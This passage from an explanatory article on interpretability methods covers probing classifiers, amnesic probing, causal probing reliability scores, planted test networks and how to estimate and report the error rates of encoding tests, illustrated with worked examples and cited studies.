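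Removing any set of directions can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives the results for BERT when its input included the word it had to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
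|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could decode phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing them did no damage. Removing the part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was only about 0.09, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

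The drop from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears. BERT's layer has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal must have taken other information too.

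Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries also depends on the inputs. When the experimenters hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removal lowered it by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. These effects are small but opposite to the result with visible words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

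### How removal can give the wrong answer

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that using a probing classifier to remove a variable can damage a network that never used it, because a classifier trained to predict one variable also draws on features that correlate with it.

In the example network, let the output be h1, so the network uses z and only carries u, and suppose that z and u correlate at 0.9 in the data. A linear regression that predicts u from the activations gives h1 a weight of 0.26 and h2 a weight of 0.36, because h1 tracks z and z helps predict u. Removing the direction given by these weights replaces h1 with 0.66h1 − 0.47h2. The output now depends on u, and its average squared change is 32% of its original variance. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses u. The change is 1.7% at a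 correlation of 0.6 and zero at a correlation of zero.

In this example, the regression relies on h1 because h2 contains noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen without noise, even when the variable's own features identify it perfectly. They studied classifiers that place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. If some other feature also separates those examples, a boundary that also depends on that feature can be placed further from them. The classifier therefore uses the other feature too, although the variable's own features would be enough to classify every example correctly.

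Kumar and colleagues also proved that repeated removal can eventually destroy all the information in the activations. In experiments on four datasets, removal destroyed more task information as the correlation between the variable and the task grew stronger, until the network did no better than chance. When they applied removal to a classifier that did not use the variable, the resulting classifier either used the variable or was less accurate, regardless of the strength of the correlation.

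They name *Amnesic Probing* as one of the methods affected. Their argument casts more doubt on its positive results than on its negative ones. Word accuracy might drop because the removal also took out a correlated feature. But if accuracy stays the same even though the removal took out too much, the network probably does not need the variable in that layer. Giving the labels back only partly solves the problem, because the retrained layers can use u to reconstruct some of a lost z when the two are correlated.

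#### Swapping the component that an encoding model finds

A researcher who has fitted an encoding model can avoid the classifier. The joint coefficients estimate how much each activation changes with u when the other variables stay the same. To see what the output would have been with a different value, u′, the researcher computes

h′ = h + b(u′ − u)

where b is the list of coefficients for u. In the example, b is 1 for h2 and 0 for every other activation. Changing u from 0 to 1 therefore raises h2 by 1 and leaves the output alone, which is the right answer even when z and u correlate at 0.9, provided there is enough data to separate them.

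This method has the same weaknesses as the regression it uses. If the researcher never recorded z, the coefficient of u for h1 becomes 1.8, and the swap appears to show that the output depends on u. If the activations contain only the product of two variables, the coefficients are zero, so the swap changes nothing and the test misses the variable.

When the researcher can edit the input, the most reliable option is to copy the whole layer from an input that differs only in the variable, as builders do when they check a planted network. This requires no probe or regression. Changing only the variable is possible for a lens in a photograph, but changing the tense of a sentence usually changes some of its words as well.

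#### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring interventions on activations by completeness, which is how fully they change the target variable, and selectivity, which is how well they leave other variables alone. An incomplete removal can make a used variable look unused, because later layers may use what is left. If the removal also affects other variables, the output may change for that reason, and a variable that is only carried can look used. The review *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that completeness and selectivity tend to conflict, since more powerful interventions may also disturb other variables more.

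To measure selectivity, researchers use a probe for another variable and compare its predicted probabilities before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − shift / largest possible shift

For a variable with two values, the shift is the change in the probability of either value. If a probe gives the past tense a probability of 0.9 before an intervention on the subject's number and 0.6 afterwards, the shift is 0.3. The largest possible shift is 0.9, because the probability could have fallen to 0. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

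An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, so the two scores are combined as a harmonic mean, called reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is about 0.77 when completeness is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. An intervention that does nothing has zero completeness and zero reliability.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare its method with three others on the language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method had perfect completeness and usually the highest reliability, though a competing method was more selective on one set of sentences.

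Such scores help in choosing an intervention, but they depend on probes, which have the weakness that Kumar and colleagues identified. If a probe for tense also relies on features of the subject's number, a perfectly selective change to the number will look like damage to tense. The scores also cannot show how often claims about use are right, because no one knows which of these properties the two language models use. Planted networks can show this because their use of the variable is known.

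### A two-stage procedure and its error rate

An encoding test is much easier to run on many variables than an intervention is, so it makes sense to use it as a filter. The researcher runs the encoding test on every candidate variable, applies the intervention to those that pass, and reports a variable as used only if both results are positive.

A used variable must pass both tests, so the detection rate of the whole procedure is

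P(passes encoding test | used) × P(passes intervention | used and passed encoding test)

The false positive rate for carried variables, or for absent ones, is the same product with "carried" or "absent" in place of "used".

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are used, 150 are carried but unused, and 800 are absent. Each used or carried variable accounts for 1% of an activation's variance, and the encoding test is the simple one from the previous section, run on 500 inputs. Assume the intervention gives a positive result for 80% of used variables, 10% of carried ones and 5% of absent ones. The table shows the expected results for two thresholds on the encoding test.

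| | Lowest R² of 0.8% | Lowest R² of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that need an intervention | 162 | 326 |
| Used variables reported | 24 | 33 |
| Carried variables reported | 9 | 12 |
| Absent variables reported | 2 | 8 |
| Share of reported variables that are used | 69% | 62% |
| Used variables missed | 51% | 34% |

At the stricter threshold, the encoding test alone would flag the same 162 variables, and only 19% of them are used. Adding the intervention raises that share to 69%. But the intervention cannot recover a variable the encoding test has already discarded, so a lenient threshold is often worth the extra interventions. This matters most for variables like the odd-or-even feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, which the network needed even though it explained little of the variance.

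The figures for absent variables hold only if the intervention gives false positives for just 5% of those that pass the encoding test. The true rate may be much higher, because the same correlation can produce false positives in both tests. In the original example network, the variable a passes a marginal encoding test because it correlates with z. A probe for a relies on h1, and removing that direction destroys the output. Suppose that 30 of the 40 absent variables that pass the stricter threshold do so for this reason, and that the intervention is positive for all 30. The procedure then reports about 64 variables, of which only 38% are used.

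Intervening on the input protects best against this error. Changing the variable *a* in the generator changes no activation, which exposes the mistake. When researchers cannot edit the input, measuring unique variance on held-out data screens out most such variables before the intervention, provided the variables they correlate with were also recorded.

A validation study has to run the complete procedure on networks whose use of the variable is known, because multiplying error rates from separate studies assumes that the two tests fail independently. The study should include networks that use the variable, networks that carry it without using it, and networks that lack it but carry something correlated with it. If the procedure reports use in 18 of 200 networks that only carry the variable, its false positive rate for those networks is 9%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

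The study should report how often the procedure wrongly labels carried variables as used, separately from the rate for absent variables. In the example with the stricter threshold, before allowing for shared errors, these rates are 6.1% for carried variables and 0.25% for absent ones. The pooled rate is only 1.2% because absent variables are so common among the candidates. A researcher whose candidates are mostly visible in the input should expect a rate closer to 6%.

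## Judging whether the error rates hold for other networks

Researchers measure error rates on planted networks but want to rely on them for other networks, such as a large language model, where nobody knows the right answers. The most disputed point about this kind of validation is whether they can.

### The objection

A typical planted network has a few variables, most of them with simple linear effects. A large language model may have thousands of features that overlap in the same activations and interact with each other, so a test that works well on a planted network could fail on a language model.

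The builder of a planted network also has a complete list of its variables, which may matter more than size or linearity. In the example network, a joint regression gives no credit to the absent variable, a, only because z is also on the list. A researcher's list for a language model will probably omit many variables like z. So a test with a 5% false positive rate on a thousand planted networks might have a much higher rate on the language model, and the validation would not reveal it.

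Researchers who build such networks largely accept the objection. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. Gupta and colleagues note that each InterpBench network performs one small task, while a language model performs many subtasks to predict the next token. They did not try sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding features, because their networks have too few features for a meaningful test. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a study of hundreds of small models trained on artificial tasks, warns that its conditions may not hold for real-world models. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), assumptions that look valid in a controlled setting may fail silently in deployment.

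### Why an easy case is still informative

Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that cannot find the right answer in their networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. Lindner and colleagues compare doing interpretability research without networks whose workings are known to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

This reply applies only to failures, and it assumes that the planted network is easier in every way that matters. InterpBench's networks have unusually small gradients, so they may not be easier for methods that rely on gradients. A builder should therefore find the cause of a failure before assuming the failure will recur in other networks.

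Passing an easy test is weaker evidence, but the builder can strengthen it by making the networks more realistic one step at a time. The builder might add variables, mix them across activations, encode some nonlinearly, and finally withhold some from the person who runs the test. Suppose one test has false positive rates of 5%, 5% and 6% in layers of 10, 100 and 1,000 activations, and another has rates of 5%, 9% and 20%. Neither result proves anything about a layer of 10,000, but trying the first test there would be reasonable, while trusting the second would be unwise.

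Gupta and colleagues tested whether their InterpBench networks were more realistic than Tracr's compiled networks, in which most weights and activations are zero. For each of 11 randomly chosen tasks, they compared a compiled network, an InterpBench network and an ordinarily trained one. They ran ACDC, a method for finding the components that matter to a task, and replaced the components it rejected with their averages. As they varied ACDC's threshold, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of the compiled ones did.

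An encoding test never uses a network's weights, so it matters little that the InterpBench networks have realistic ones. Anyone validating such a test should instead compare the networks' activations, including how much of their variance lies in a few directions and how slowly they change from token to token.

The choice of test networks can change which method looks better. In earlier comparisons on a few tasks, some of them compiled with Tracr, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing. On the 16 main InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better, with a 74% chance of outscoring subnetwork probing on randomly chosen networks. One possible reason is that the InterpBench networks are more realistic, but the new comparison also covered more tasks.

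### Known networks in place of a brain

Han and colleagues, whose encoding model mistook ResNet18 for a network with feedback, also measured how such errors depend on the test conditions. The candidates were six image networks: three convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), a recurrent network, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The target network, which stood in for the brain, differed from its matching candidate only in random seed, except that the target and candidate MLP-Mixers had identical weights.

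The researchers ran 3,200 images of synthetic objects through the target and the candidates. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target and used ridge regression to predict each unit's activity from each candidate's activations. A candidate's score was the median correlation between predicted and actual activity, taken from the candidate's best layer. In some of the target layers where the right candidate scored highest, its lead was not statistically significant.

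They also tried centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar, without fitting a regression. It gave the highest score to the right architecture for every target they tested. Some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the right one was identical to the target. The gap widened when the researchers used all the target's units instead of 3,000.

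To compare conditions, they calculated an index of how far the right candidate stood out:

index = (right score − average wrong score) / (right score + average wrong score)

If the right candidate scored 0.8 and the others averaged 0.6, the index would be 0.14. The index was higher for deeper layers. It was also higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, whichever network was the target. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of every other kind, so the smaller sample may explain part of that difference.

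In the last experiment, none of the candidates had exactly the target's architecture. The researchers compared a target with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, and asked only whether it was convolutional or a transformer. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | Layers | No clear difference with regression | No clear difference with kernel alignment |
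|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 1 | 7 |

An error rate measured at one depth, with one set of images, may be wrong for another layer of the same network. The conditions were also better than is possible in any brain study, because the networks had no noise and the researchers could record thousands of units. Very different networks predicted recordings from monkeys with almost equal scores in three of four visual areas. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the monkeys' brain activity at least as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet.

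### Held-out data from the same distribution

Testing on new data doesn't help if the new data contain the same misleading correlations as the old. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated zebrafish larva whose neural circuit they knew completely. The fish watched moving stripes under four conditions, which differed in the direction of motion each eye saw. They trained models on three conditions, tested them on later recordings from the same three, and reserved the fourth as a new kind of stimulus.

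In two automated searches, a language model wrote and revised code to find models that predicted the activity of 36 neural units. One search was unconstrained, and the other used the circuit's wiring diagram, which shows which connections exist but not their strengths. The table gives the average error in predicted activity, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the error in the connection strengths implied by each model.

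| Model | Test error, familiar stimuli | Error, new stimulus | Connection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Median of the 50 best unconstrained | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| Best with wiring diagram | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Median of the 50 best with wiring diagram | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

The best unconstrained model was almost perfect on familiar stimuli, but its error was about 2,800 times as large on the new stimulus. It predicted one brain area's activity largely from that area's own past activity, although in the real circuit the area responds to signals from another area. This worked as long as the stimuli resembled those in training.

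Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has the right mechanism. Their results support this within the unconstrained search, where the model with the best test score did about 17 times worse on the new stimulus than the median of the top 50. But ranking by test accuracy gave the right order between the two searches, since the best model with the wiring diagram also had the lower test error. The gap between the two best models was much smaller on familiar stimuli (0.00004) than on the new one (0.14), so test error hid its size.

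A small error on new stimuli does not prove that a model is right, either. The typical unconstrained model had a far smaller error on the new stimulus than the best unconstrained model, but its connection strengths were about as wrong.

An encoding test has the same weakness. If a researcher fits a regression on a alone in the example network and scores it on inputs where a and z are unrelated, the predictions only add error. They add 1.44 to the layer's variance of 10, so R² falls from 14.4% to 1 − 11.44/10, or −14.4%. The score for z stays at 40%.

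R² can fall on new inputs even when the original result was a true positive. If z varied half as widely in the new inputs, it would contribute 1 to the variance instead of 4, and its R² would drop from 40% to 14%, although the network and the fitted weight would be the same. The researcher should therefore also compare the weights fitted on the two sets of inputs.

### Effects that hold only under some conditions

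A validation study can also miss an error if the builder did not plant the kind of effect that causes it. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, gives an example from research on connectomes, maps of the connections between neurons. Researchers often build a model on a fly's real wiring, compare it with the same model on shuffled wiring, and conclude that the wiring matters if the model performs better with the real wiring. But the map does not include other properties the model needs, such as how excitable each type of neuron is. Modellers often adjust these properties until the model works with the real wiring, then use the same settings for the shuffled wiring.

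Liu tested this procedure and two alternatives on simulated scores with a planted effect. Each simulation covered 200 combinations of six unknown properties. One alternative gave each wiring its own best settings, and the other did the same but allowed only settings consistent with independent data. In the last scenario, the real wiring had an advantage only when one property was below 0.4, and the data ruled out that range.

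| Planted effect | True average effect | Settings tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately within the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.004 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Constant | +0.080 | +0.082 | +0.079 | +0.079 |
| Advantage only below 0.4 | −0.015 | +0.028 | +0.023 | −0.004 |

All three procedures were accurate when the effect was zero or constant, so they would all have passed a validation with only those two scenarios. In the third scenario, the usual procedure gave the wrong sign because it kept the settings where the real wiring did well, and the real wiring had the advantage in most of those. Tuning each wiring separately also gave a positive result, which was correct for comparing each wiring at its best, but that is a different question. Within the range that the data allowed, the true effect was −0.045. The estimate of −0.004 was too close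 to zero to establish even the direction with confidence.

The third scenario resembles a result from Liu's model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. In that model, the real wiring outperformed one kind of shuffled wiring by 0.09 under each of the first two procedures and underperformed it by 0.09 under the third. Brain imaging puts the property that decides the outcome at a value where the model with the real wiring barely learns, so the result may reflect the model more than the fly.

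Encoding tests can get the sign of an effect wrong when they use only some of the inputs. Suppose an activation rises by 1 with each unit of speaker pitch in 40% of recordings and falls by 1 in the other 60%, so the average effect is −0.2. Researchers often analyse only the inputs that a network handled correctly. If these include all the recordings in which the activation rises but only a third of the others, the average effect among them is +0.33. Someone building a test network will discover this error only by planting a variable whose effect depends on the input and then analysing only the inputs that the network handled correctly.

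### Planting variables in a copy of the target

Researchers can answer the realism objection most directly by planting variables in the network they want to study. Liu did something similar with placebo comparisons, labeling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with other shuffled wirings. Any consistent advantage must come from the procedure. The usual procedure gave the placebo an average advantage in all six kinds of shuffled wiring, ranging from 0.015 to 0.184.

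The simplest placebo for an encoding test is an absent variable, such as real labels attached to the wrong documents. Testing many of these on the target network gives a false positive rate for that network. To imitate a variable missing from the list, the researcher can generate an absent variable that correlates with a recorded one, then leave the recorded one out of the regression. Repeating this at several correlations shows how much an incomplete list could raise the false positive rate.

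The researcher can measure false negatives by running the dose experiment on the target's own activations. For claims about use, they can fine-tune and check a matched pair of copies of the target, one that should use the variable and one that should not.

These experiments keep the target's width, its many other features and its uneven variance. They still leave some doubt because an added variable has a simple linear code, unlike some variables the network learned for itself, and fine-tuning may change the features that made the target realistic. The researcher can check for such changes by comparing the scores of other variables before and after fine-tuning.

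A laboratory with several similar models will want to know whether validating one is enough. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They fitted linear maps between the activations of 110 pairs of language models and used them to transfer tools such as a sentiment probe and a direction that controls refusals. How well a tool transferred depended on the data used to fit the map. The results suggest that large models can organise information in similar ways, at least for the inputs covered. But the study tested whether tools transfer, not whether error rates do, so the researcher should at least repeat the placebo test on each model, which takes little effort.

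### Matching the target and keeping some networks blind

When the builder constructs separate networks, they should resemble the target in the properties that affect an encoding test.

| Property | What to measure on the target |
|---|---|
| Width | the number of activations, and how much of their variance lies in a few directions |
| Sample size | the number of independent documents or speakers, not of tokens or frames |
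| Correlations | how strongly the world variables correlate with each other, and how slowly they and the activations change |
| Signal strength | the range of scores in the target, down to the smallest share of variance that would matter |

The builder should also vary each property above and below its measured value in the target, because the measurements are uncertain and the target may be close to the point where the test becomes unreliable. The builder should test some combinations too, such as strong correlations in a small sample.

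Some of the networks should be tested blind, by someone who does not know the variables' roles. A tester who knows the roles may choose a coding, penalty or threshold that happens to give the right answers. A colleague can keep the list of roles until the results are final. Liu took a related precaution by writing down four predictions before repeating the mushroom-body analysis with new settings and new shuffled wirings. All four were correct, but Liu did not register them with a third party, so nobody else can verify when they were written.

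### How many detections are correct

Even if the error rates hold exactly for another network, the chance that a particular detection is correct also depends on what fraction of the tested variables that network encodes. Suppose a test detects 90% of encoded variables, has a false positive rate of 5%, and is applied to 1,000 variables, of which the network encodes 100. The test detects 90 of the 100 encoded variables and 45 of the 900 others, so about two thirds of its 135 detections are correct.

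| Variables encoded | Correct detections per 1,000 variables | False detections per 1,000 variables | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Researchers are closer to the top row if they test a few variables for which there is already good evidence, and closer to the bottom if they search through everything that might be encoded.

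The result is also sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. A study of 200 networks leaves that rate uncertain, between 2% and 9%. If one variable in ten is encoded, 83% of detections would be correct at the low end of that range and 53% at the high end. If the test performed worse on the target than on the planted networks, with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, only 40% of its detections would be correct.

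The share of variables that a network encodes is usually unknown, but the researcher can estimate it from the share that the test flags:

share encoded = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the test flags 13.5% of variables, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. If it flags 6%, the estimate is 1.2%, and only about 18% of the detections are correct. If it flags well under 5% of a large number of variables, the false positive rate from the planted networks must be too high for this target.

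### What to report

Readers can judge whether the error rates apply to their own network if the validation study reports:

- the claim under test (information, dependence or use), the scaling of the activations and the minimum share of variance that counts
- how many networks the builder made, how many the builder discarded and why
- false positive and false negative rates with their standard errors, separately for absent, carried and used variables
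- the rates at each width, sample size, correlation and signal strength, including the settings at which the test broke down
- the kinds of effect that the builder planted, such as linear, product or conditional effects, and the known kinds that the builder left out
- the results for blind networks, separately from the rest
- the results of planting variables in a copy of the target
- the assumed share of variables that the target encodes, and the share of detections that should then be correct
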